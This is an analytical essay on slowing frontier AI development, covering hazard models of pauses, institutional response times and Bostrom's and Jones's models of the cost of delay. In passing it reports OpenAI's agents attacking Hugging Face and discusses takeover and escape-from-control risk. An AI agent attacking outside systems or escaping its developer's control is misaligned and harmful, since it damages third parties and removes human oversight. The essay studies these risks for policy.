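Gan chose the yield of 8.3% a month to make the risk after a year's pause come out at 40%, so this table is not evidence that a pause would have that effect. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60%, the same method would have given a yield of about 3.6% a month. The group was also describing a system of risk assessments, which Gan assumed could be treated as a pause. The model is useful for working out what else must be true if these judgments are right, such as when a pause helps most and how weak safety research can be before a promise of safety fails.

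### The value of a month

The value of a month is the reduction in total catastrophe risk bought by one more month of delay. Gan measures it in cumulative hazard:

*value of a month = m × A − w*

A month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the knowledge that a month of research adds, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of waiting that month. At the start of the takeoff this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117, so the first month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

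The value then falls, and it turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The timing matters because, in Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the frontier moves through the upper half of the capability range.

The benefit of a pause also depends heavily on what the developer does with the chips it frees. If the developer moves them from capability research to safety research, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast and the first month is worth 0.255. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, knowledge grows at half the usual rate. Gan also lets the stock of chips grow during the pause and places each pause at its best date. A year's pause then cuts the probability by 55 points if the freed chips go to safety research and by 12 points if all chips serve customers,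 so on these assumptions a pause without a safety programme wastes most of the extra time.

### Early or late?

Gan's formula favours an early pause, but the AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth more late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AIs could help with alignment and governance. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a cautious company in the lead, also favours a later pause. Its default recommendation is to pause when AIs can automate both AI research and technical safety work, because a later slowdown gets more safety work out of them.

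Gan tests this disagreement with a 12-month pause in which the freed chips go to safety research. If research stays equally productive and its results stay useful, pausing immediately is best and cuts the probability from 75% to 15%. An immediate pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. Waiting helps noticeably only if, in addition, half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end. The best time to start is then month 9.2, which cuts the probability by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

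Three points is a modest gain from waiting, but assuming that safety research only triples in speed may be too cautious. The roadmap's forecast is that AI will triple the effective labour in AI research well before the recommended pause. If safety research sped up tenfold or more, a late pause could gain much more. It would also be harder to time, because someone would have to recognise the right moment shortly before capability began to rise at its fastest.

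### The minimum learning time

Suppose a government promises that the hazard will never exceed a set ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so the United States could lose its lead if the delay were longer.

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three frontier companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model of the takeoff would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. The time needed to close that gap follows in four steps:

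1. The required knowledge is *ln(2.82/0.0492)* = 4.05, enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times.
2. If the developer put all its chips into safety research, *S* would grow by 0.236 a month. That is 20 times the usual share of chips but only 2.74 times the usual rate of learning, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.
3. The minimum learning time is therefore 4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.
4. The promises leave 30 months, made up of the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff and the 12 months of permitted delay.

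The 17.2 months of safety research need not all add delay, since a developer can do the research while it advances. At the productivity Gan assumes, the research fits within the 30 months available. At half that productivity, it would take 34.4 months and no longer fit. If productivity were below 57% of Gan's assumption (17.2/30), the government could not keep both promises under any rule, because the necessary knowledge would not exist in time.

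Even 0.57 is optimistic. It supposes that every chip works on safety for all 30 months, which would leave none to advance capability.

### Learning first, then replaying

Gan therefore describes a policy, learn-then-replay, that could keep both promises in practice. For the first 12 months of the takeoff, the developer uses all its chips for safety research and does not advance. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late.

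The replay needs a smaller share of the developer's chips because the total stock quadrupled during the year of learning. Research that would have taken half of the chips now takes one eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research, so knowledge keeps growing almost as fast as before while the models become more capable.

This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. The probability of catastrophe is 8% at 0.69 times the assumed productivity and 2% at the assumed productivity, compared with 75% at full speed. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan has neither found a policy that fulfills both promises nor shown that none exists.

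In exchange for this safety, customers receive no AI services for 30 months. They lose all of the value those services would have had over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. The five-year loss looks small because Gan's model restores full service afterwards, when the systems are far better. A government would find it hard to impose 30 months without any service from the leading models.

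Better evidence about the productivity of safety research could reduce the loss to customers. If the government could be sure that this research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could shorten its learning period to 7.5 months. During the replay, it would give 39% of its chips to customers, 40% to safety research and 21% to capability research. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe would be 8%.

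Some safety gains require no delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which a developer moves chips from its customers to safety research without delaying any capability. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Supporters of pacing therefore have to show what delay adds to a larger safety budget. Delay adds a good deal in Gan's scenario, but the larger budget doesn't reduce the developer's lead over a rival.

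### Lower starting risks and a slower takeoff

Many people would reject a starting risk of 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5% to 10%. To test lower risks, Gan assumes that the 12-month pause still removes the same proportion of cumulative hazard, about 63%. The results of the pause then follow:

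| Probability at full speed | Probability after the pause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 points |

Someone who starts from 5% therefore gains less than a tenth as much safety from the same extra year as someone who starts from 75%, and should be willing to give up much less for it.

The productivity floors of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same at lower starting risks only because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk. At a starting risk of 5%, the ceiling is 0.0018 a month. If the government kept it at 0.0492, the final model's state risk would be only about twice that limit, and the minimum learning time would fall from 17 months to about three.

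A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep. If it lasts 36 months, researchers have 48 months to learn, and the floor falls from 0.57 to 0.50 for any policy and from 0.69 to 0.59 for learn-then-replay. But customers go without service for four years, and the loss over five years rises from 13% to 43%. Gan treats 36 months as a slow case because the AI Futures Project's model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period.

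### Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research

All these results depend on how much safety research reduces the hazard, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this. Researchers can't collect the data from catastrophes, because a single one would be irreversible. They can count milder failures, but it is unclear how those relate to catastrophe.

OpenAI achieved its hundredfold reduction by running its models in a different set-up. The reduction amounts to 6.6 halvings, more than the 5.8 needed to meet Gan's ceiling. This does not mean the problem is solved, because the figure concerns one kind of behaviour in present models, and a more capable model might behave differently in the same set-up.

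Knowledge gained from present models may also fail to carry over to later ones. If half of it becomes useless over the takeoff, learn-then-replay fails at the productivity Gan assumes for safety research and works only if productivity is at least 1.07 times as high. Safety research can also speed up the capabilities it is meant to make safe. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work. If a fifth of safety compute also advanced capability, the benefit of a year's pause with safety research would fall from 55 points to 49.

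In the absence of measurements, people rely on judgment. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes scenarios that differ in political will and in how much lead time developers can spend on safety. A table that Charbel Raphael posted on the Alignment Forum attaches a risk of AI takeover to each:

| Plan | Time for safety work | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| A: strong international cooperation | 10 years | 7% |
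| B: the US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C: the leading company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 20% |
| D: a small team inside a company | little or none | 45% |

In these figures, the first few months reduce the hazard far more than the following years do. Moving from Plan D to Plan C removes 63% of the cumulative hazard, the same proportion as Gan's pause. That agreement is weak support, because the AI Futures Project uses the same family of plans and the numbers may share an origin. The plans also differ in more than time, since a company willing to use its lead for safety probably takes more care in other ways.

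The AI2040 roadmap is much more pessimistic about Plan C. It assumes that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and spends most of it on safety, yet it calls misaligned AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome". That is far from the 20 percent estimate, though both assume roughly the same number of months. The case that extra time can reduce the risk is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how much, and a developer that slowed down would have good reason to spend part of the time checking whether its safety research was working.

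## Whether institutions would use the time, and whether they could be made faster

Safety research is only one use for extra time. Power companies, hospitals, agencies and legislatures would also have to act during that time, and governments used the years after the 2023 pause letter unevenly. Some writers therefore want to speed up institutions instead of slowing down AI.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

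*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Pacing acts on the first stage, limits on release act on the second, and adaptation acts on the last three. A society can adapt by making dangerous uses harder or less worthwhile, defending itself when someone tries anyway, and remedying the damage when the defence fails.

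They expect limits on capabilities to work less well over time because training keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to small firms and even individuals. If that is right, pacing can allow more time for adaptation but can't replace it.

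One of their examples is a small group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the group uses a model to find a flaw in an electricity network's control software, the network goes down, and patients die in hospitals without power. Governments can try to avoid such attacks by agreeing to track and prosecute attackers across borders. Engineers can defend the network by using AI to find and patch the flaws first. Hospitals can limit the damage by installing backup power, and cities can do so by rehearsing how to restart the grid.

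Bernardi and colleagues do not say how long any of this takes. Several of the figures below come from *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

| Measure | Purpose | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to new models for defenders | Defend | up to 30 days before release |
| National programme to find and patch flaws in open-source code | Defend | 3 years |
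| Automatic rewriting of critical open-source code in a safer language | Defend | complete before 2030 |
| Treaty on prosecuting attackers | Avoid | possibly years |
| New long-distance power lines, as alternative routes | Remedy | about 10 years |

The power line figure is the American average for planning, permits and construction. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the early access comes from a June 2026 presidential order that also required agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding flaws and distributing patches.

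Attackers may need much less time than this. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models and models that anyone can download trail the frontier by about eight months. They expected Chinese organisations to have the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare when they wrote. To finish by then, the three-year patching programme would have had to start at the end of 2023. They also estimate that AI's hacking skills double about every five months, which would mean seven doublings, or more than a hundredfold increase, in three years.

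Even an unfinished programme helps, because engineers can patch the most widely used code first. But a slowdown of a few months would allow time for only a small part of this work, so how much gets done depends largely on how early governments begin.

### What governments did after 2023

The first federal measures came before any AI system had caused a serious incident. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that imposed testing and reporting duties on AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters recounts. The Commerce Department had also proposed a permanent reporting rule. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government never finalized the rule.

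California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was another attempt to act early. It would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold.

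Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. In June 2025 it considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. California and New York then passed their transparency laws, the clearest American case of legislators acting on foresight.

The federal government moved faster after a shock. By April 2026 Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed the order on early access, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. The order focuses on cybersecurity, so Mythos was probably one of its causes, but it is weak. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), developers may decline to take part, and the order asks for 30 days of access, down from 90 in earlier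 drafts.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. The White House reached its accord with the industry in September, though it was only "morally binding", as Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. By early December Congress had three serious bills before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest, and the first to address pacing directly. It would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to keep the growth of capabilities within set bounds.

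Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Even if the Act became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face.

Deadlines have mattered less so far. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which will be an early test of whether a deadline alone can produce action. In September, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that there had been "no serious effort" to control AI. That is unfair to the states but nearly true of binding federal rules.

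### Would a slowdown remove the pressure to act?

If governments mostly respond to shocks, a slowdown might postpone the shocks along with the danger, and Congress could waste the extra year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a related problem, which is that people find it hard to agree that something serious is happening when each advance is modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as the point at which AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' work.

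This objection is strong against a pause that comes before any warning, but weaker against a steady speed limit. Suppose an alarming incident happens at one level of capability and a catastrophe becomes possible *d* points higher. If capability rises by *v* points a month, a government has *d/v* months between the two. With *d* at 12 and *v* at 2, it has six months, so a legislature that waits for the incident and then needs a year to act will be too late.

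Halving the speed gives that legislature 12 months, which is just enough. A six-month pause right after the incident would also give it 12 months, but the same pause before the incident would give it no extra time to respond. A government that only reacts can therefore benefit from pacing if the slowdown covers the time after the warning. The attack on Hugging Face may have been such a warning.

The example also assumes that a milder incident comes first. Societies have often learned from harm. In Britain, pedestrian deaths rose for years before speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful walkers brought them down. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well understood. Many people died, but the survivors could correct the mistake, which would be impossible after an irreversible loss of control over AI. Bernardi and colleagues add that mass job losses might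 cause political instability that is much harder to repair than the first layoffs.

Biological weapons pose a similar problem. Fist and colleagues argue that an attack takes less time and money to prepare than a defence, which depends on factories, stockpiles and ventilation in buildings. A government that waited for the first attack would start building its defences during the epidemic. Among other measures, Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens in wastewater, travellers and clinics.

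A visible trend does not always create pressure, either. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall. Meanwhile, the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, enough to grow more than ninefold in ten years.

Pressure can also produce bad policy. Fist and Khan, writing on their own, worry that a frightened public would demand measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would hold back useful AI along with dangerous research. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare hurried fixes to the shortcuts programmers take under a deadline, each of which makes later changes harder until someone has to rebuild the foundations. The pressure argument explains when governments act, but it gives little reason to prefer laws made in an emergency.

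### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock would leave the speed of AI alone for now, with governments avoiding restrictive rules but spending almost without limit on preparing to make good ones. They think AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, though nobody knows what it will be able to do. They expect its military uses to make some government oversight unavoidable, and governments need years to build the necessary expertise.

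Their proposals include confidential reports to the government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies. They also want flexible rules. For example, an agency could define "frontier model" and update the definition without a new law, which would have avoided the problem with SB 1047. Other rules could take effect only once AI reached a stated capability.

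They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of improving how the transition goes. Given their assumptions, this is a persuasive case for spending money, but experts are scarcer than money. Companies can pay AI specialists many times a government salary. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, also identifies talent as a major early bottleneck and suggests borrowing staff from universities and non-profits.

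Some people fear that a government with more power to regulate would use it too soon, or against its political enemies. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information and expertise rather than powers of command. They leave out wider emergency powers for this reason, and they suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

A harder problem is that capacity helps only if someone uses it. The 2023 reporting system was the kind of preparation they recommend, but the next president abandoned it. A law would be harder to undo than an executive order, so they want Congress to give the testing centre a permanent legal basis. But Congress would have to act before it feels much pressure to do so.

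### The Institute for Progress proposals

Fist and Khan take a position between the July statement and Winter and Bullock. They break the statement into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to pace AI progress is a good response.

On the first claim, Fist and Khan find evidence of rapid progress but no firm date. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. In one project on an open safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Fist and Khan thought it unclear whether automation had yet accelerated AI progress overall, but METR's later assessment of Anthropic has removed some of that doubt.

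They consider the dangers plausible but hard to evaluate. To pace AI progress, they would first define which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips from that research to safety, defence or useful applications. They are unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

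Their 23 recommendations are meant to be worth adopting either way. Each should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if automated research proves harmless. It should also avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

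The recommendation most relevant to the speed of government is to give the testing centre at least $84 million a year, staff inside the frontier companies and direct access to senior officials. The recommendation uses the centre's earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kornbluh puts its present budget at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Even $84 million would be small compared with the cost of the systems the centre has to test.

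Better defences also raise the level of AI capability at which a slowdown becomes necessary. Fist and colleagues argue that if engineers had already secured the world's important software, the government might not have restricted a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable after its release. Such defences help much less against an AI that escapes control inside a laboratory, because securing other software does not make the AI itself safer.

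### Deadlines and AI for officials

A deadline can speed up an agency, but its effect depends on what happens when the agency misses it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI build its expertise and then test the most capable models before release. If CAISI did not finish a test in time, the company could release the model without penalty. Kornbluh prefers the approach Congress once took to hazardous waste, in which default rules took effect if the regulator was late.

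These two designs give companies opposite incentives. Under OpenAI's design, a company could benefit from an underfunded testing centre. Under Kornbluh's, a company that disliked the default rules would want the agency to have enough staff to replace them on time. The default rules might be crude, but they would prevent companies from using the agency's slowness as a reason to go faster.

AI could do some of the agencies' work. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments could act now to simplify purchasing, agree on confidentiality terms with developers and train staff. Models could then summarise evidence, forecast the effects of a rule or check a draft for mistakes.

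The possible gain depends on how much of a decision consists of such work. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process becomes *1/((1 − p) + p/s)* times as fast. Suppose a new rule takes 12 months, eight for research and drafting and four for consultation and votes. If AI makes research and drafting ten times as fast, the rule takes 4.8 months, 2.5 times as fast as before. Even if research and drafting were instant, the rule would still take four months because of consultation and votes.

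Officials could go further by letting AI make the decisions. Bernardi and colleagues treat this as a separate threat, in which institutions hand over one decision after another because AI seems more efficient, until people can no longer oversee the results. The months that people spend reading and arguing are partly a safeguard, so a government should not try to remove all of them.

### Which problems can wait for better AI?

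Much of this preparation would be unnecessary if more capable AI could soon do it better. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for instance, searching for drug candidates by hand now has limited value. They would start early on a problem if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Will the problem arise before AI is able to help solve it?
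2. Will a good opportunity to deal with it disappear before then?
3. Can work now make AI's help arrive sooner, reach more people or give better advice?

An attempt by a small group to seize power with AI meets the first condition. The group might succeed using moderately capable systems and then control the more capable systems that could have helped stop it.

Some opportunities can disappear because early rules set precedents. Countries are now forming norms on autonomous weapons, and the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years. Others can disappear because some preparation, such as negotiating a treaty or educating future officeholders, takes years.

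Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider nanotechnology much less urgent because it will probably come late, although they would still like a few people to study it.

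The test relies on a forecast of the order in which capabilities will arrive, and that forecast may be wrong. It also assumes that the later AI will be trustworthy and that leaders will listen to it. These are reasons to keep some people working even on problems that seem safe to postpone.

Pacing helps most with the second question, since treaties and education take calendar time. Its effect on the first is mixed. If a dangerous capability arrives before the AI that could defend against it, slower progress gives people longer to prepare but also leaves them longer without that defence. Developers could shorten that period by working on defensive uses first.

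### Substitutes or complements

If we count only how many decisions institutions can make between one technological advance and the next, halving the speed of technology has the same effect as doubling the speed of decisions. For some threats, the two strategies are substitutes. For example, a country that patches its software twice as fast needs less delay before the next hacking model is released.

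Pacing AI and building institutional capacity are complements for the most dangerous developments. A speed limit would be hard to enforce without an agency that can measure capabilities, notice violations and revise the limit. That capacity takes years to build, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time. Winter and Bullock's programme is therefore a sensible first step even for people who disagree with their opposition to stricter rules. The two strategies conflict mainly if politicians use preparation as an excuse never to set a limit.

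Some institutions can speed up more than others, and expert agencies can probably do so most easily. Senator Mark Kelly's proposal would give several of them six months to publish safety standards for AI. But courts can slow agencies down to some extent. The Supreme Court has limited how much rule-making Congress may delegate, and it has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law. Courts themselves must wait for a dispute, hear both sides and allow appeals. AI can shorten legal research much more easily than it can shorten hearings, which the parties have a right to.

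Legislatures can act within days when enough members agree, so their main obstacle is disagreement. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law must survive a possible presidential veto. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants a bipartisan commission to build agreement quickly, like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Marsh suggests a joint committee that could last two years. That is longer than the 18-month takeoff, so the committee would have to produce results well before its term ended.

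Treaties are likely to be the hardest to speed up, because no country can hurry another's consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even superintelligence might not shorten the negotiations by much. An international speed limit on AI would itself be a treaty, so governments would have to start negotiating it long before they needed the extra time it was meant to provide.

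## What delay costs

A slower pace postpones the benefits of more capable AI along with its dangers. People could die or earn less as a result, and governments might need dangerous new powers to enforce the delay.

### Lives and income

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If advanced AI eventually prevented half of these deaths, postponing it by a month would result in about 2.6 million more deaths. Slow clinical trials would not necessarily reduce that number, because if each cure arrives a fixed time after the AI that finds it, delaying the AI by a month delays every cure by a month. The number would be smaller if something else, such as a shortage of hospitals, held medicine back, because patients would have had to wait anyway.

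In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers AI that raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year, which he calls extraordinarily rapid. Delaying that change by a year would leave consumption about 8% lower at every later date (*e^(−0.08)* ≈ 0.92), so people would reach each standard of living about ten months later. Most could bear the delay, but it would be harder on the very poor.

### Bostrom's timing model

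Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for separate work.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if *(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*, which holds for any risk below 97.1%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

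The best date depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom's solution amounts to waiting until the risk has dropped to

*p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)*

The table gives that risk and some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

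| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, people die during the delay for little gain in safety, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

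Some of these answers depend heavily on assumptions about the value of future life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again, and if extra years of life are worth less the more of them a person has, the best wait is 4.4 years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 50% a year, the same changes only move the best wait between 1.9 and 2.6 years. The case for a modest delay therefore depends less on these assumptions when safety research reduces risk quickly.

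The model also overstates the cost of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause removes 63% of the cumulative hazard. If loss of control would kill everyone, that pause raises the life expectancy of people now alive when the starting risk is above about 4% at Bostrom's death rate, or just over 1% at the actual rate. Even someone who cares only about people now alive could therefore favour a year's delay at fairly low levels of risk, provided safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

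### A short delay late in development

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, researchers must study weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns.

In one scenario, safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year before AGI. After AGI arrives, it cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. The first 3.6 months therefore lower the risk by 30%, which would have taken seven years at the pre-AGI rate. After 1.3 years the total reduction is 48%, equivalent to almost 13 years at the pre-AGI rate.

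If AGI were available today and safety research then followed this pattern, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5% and 1.3 years for 20%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it can even mean speeding up development. If AGI is five years away but the developer could reach it immediately, and the starting risk is 50%, the best choice in the model is to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% if the developer took the five years and then made the same pause.

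These rates are assumptions. The strategy also treats the launch as the dangerous moment, but an AGI could do harm while its developer was still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. If the death rate doubles, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% falls from 1.3 years to about seven months. But that calculation assumes a successful launch removes the extra danger. If the danger comes from the unlaunched AGI itself, a developer has more reason to slow down before building it.

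With better medicine, fewer people would die during a pause. If the death rate before launch fell to 1/1,400, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. Supporters of pacing therefore have a good reason to keep medical AI advancing while they slow frontier AI.

### Who gains from haste

Old, sick and poor people have the least to lose from an early launch, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. Some object that people who have reached 70 have had a full life, but he thinks they confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

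A total of life-years doesn't show how a policy distributes them. Bostrom says his probability of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would yield about as many life-years as not launching. Few people would accept that, and many of those who died would have been willing to wait.

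A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom answered that concern for living people may be one component of a more complex moral view, so its implications are worth working out. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper does favour speed in many scenarios, though Bostrom says it does not by itself support any particular policy.

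### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones approaches the problem through income. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, a figure he says is made up. He measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Society should keep using the AI as long as

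*yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate*

With these numbers, it should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

When society stops using the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before society stops, which takes 40 years and carries a *1 − e^(−0.4)* chance of extinction, or about one in three. If *γ* is 2, each doubling brings half the benefit of the one before. Society then stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all for either value of *γ*.

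In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once. These are the highest risks it should accept:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is above 1, even infinite consumption brings only a limited benefit. Longer lives can justify far more risk than faster growth can, because they directly offset the danger of death. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate of *γ*. At that value, Jones's formula limits the existential risk worth accepting for faster growth alone to about 10%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that when *γ* is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

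None of these limits is a reason to hurry. Jones compares using the AI with never using it, and notes that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's model, and after a later correction to its code, pausing is the best choice in some cases. Someone who would accept a 5% risk now should still prefer a 2% risk a year later if the added safety is worth more than the benefits lost by waiting.

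### Can faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth and safety need not conflict. If technology has already put people in a dangerous period, moving through it faster leaves less time for something to go wrong. They also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety. Existential risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, as some kinds of pollution have.

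In their example, risk starts at 0.1% a year and technology grows by 2% a year. A sudden jump of ten years' progress skips the risk of those ten years, which raises civilisation's chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%. But a civilisation that stagnates forever at any fixed level of yearly risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to X-Risk and Growth* replied that stagnation might still be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high.

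The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the advances themselves, which Gan calls step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. A faster society spends less time on each advance, so its total risk is proportional to *speed^(ζ − 1)*. Doubling the speed has no effect on total risk if *ζ* is 1, doubles it if *ζ* is 2, and cuts it by 29% if *ζ* is 0.5. This calculation holds policy fixed, but changes in policy could make acceleration safer. Nobody has measured *ζ* for frontier AI, but it could well be above 1 if rapid advances leave no time to learn from one model before building the next.

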